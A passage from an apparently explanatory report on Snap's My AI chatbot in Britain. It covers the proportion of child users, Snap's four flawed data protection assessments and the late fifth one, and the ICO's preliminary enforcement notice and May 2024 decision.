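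Children made up about 35.5 per cent of My AI's daily users in Britain while only subscribers had it, and about 13 per cent of its monthly users in April, the month of the general release. Daily and monthly figures aren't strictly comparable, and the later share is lower partly because so many adults joined. Still, in this case the users behind the paywall included an unusually high proportion of children, which counts against the second premise.

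Snap recorded in all of its first four assessments that a high risk to teenagers would remain after its safeguards. The law requires an organisation to consult the ICO before starting processing that carries such a risk, and Snap had not done so. A senior executive said in a witness statement that the company had judged the risk to be medium, and that staff had copied the mistake from one version to the next. The ICO remarked that such an important error had gone unnoticed four times in a process Snap called rigorous, but it accepted the explanation.

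In November 2023 Snap submitted a fifth assessment, which explained much more fully how My AI used people's data and what Snap would do to protect children. The ICO decided in May 2024 that this version met the requirements, leaving no grounds for an enforcement notice. It ruled only on the position as of 22 November 2023, and never reached a final decision on whether the assessment at launch had been good enough. The ICO told the industry in *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) to deal with such risks before bringing products to market.

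Snap did not have an acceptable assessment until 268 days after the subscriber launch and 217 days after the general release. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in Britain in May 2023, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). In the preliminary notice, the regulator had threatened to stop Snap from using British people's data for My AI until it approved a new assessment, which would have effectively closed the chatbot there. That threat probably explains much of the effort Snap put into the fifth version. Snap paid legal fees and spent staff time on the late assessment, but it kept My AI running throughout.
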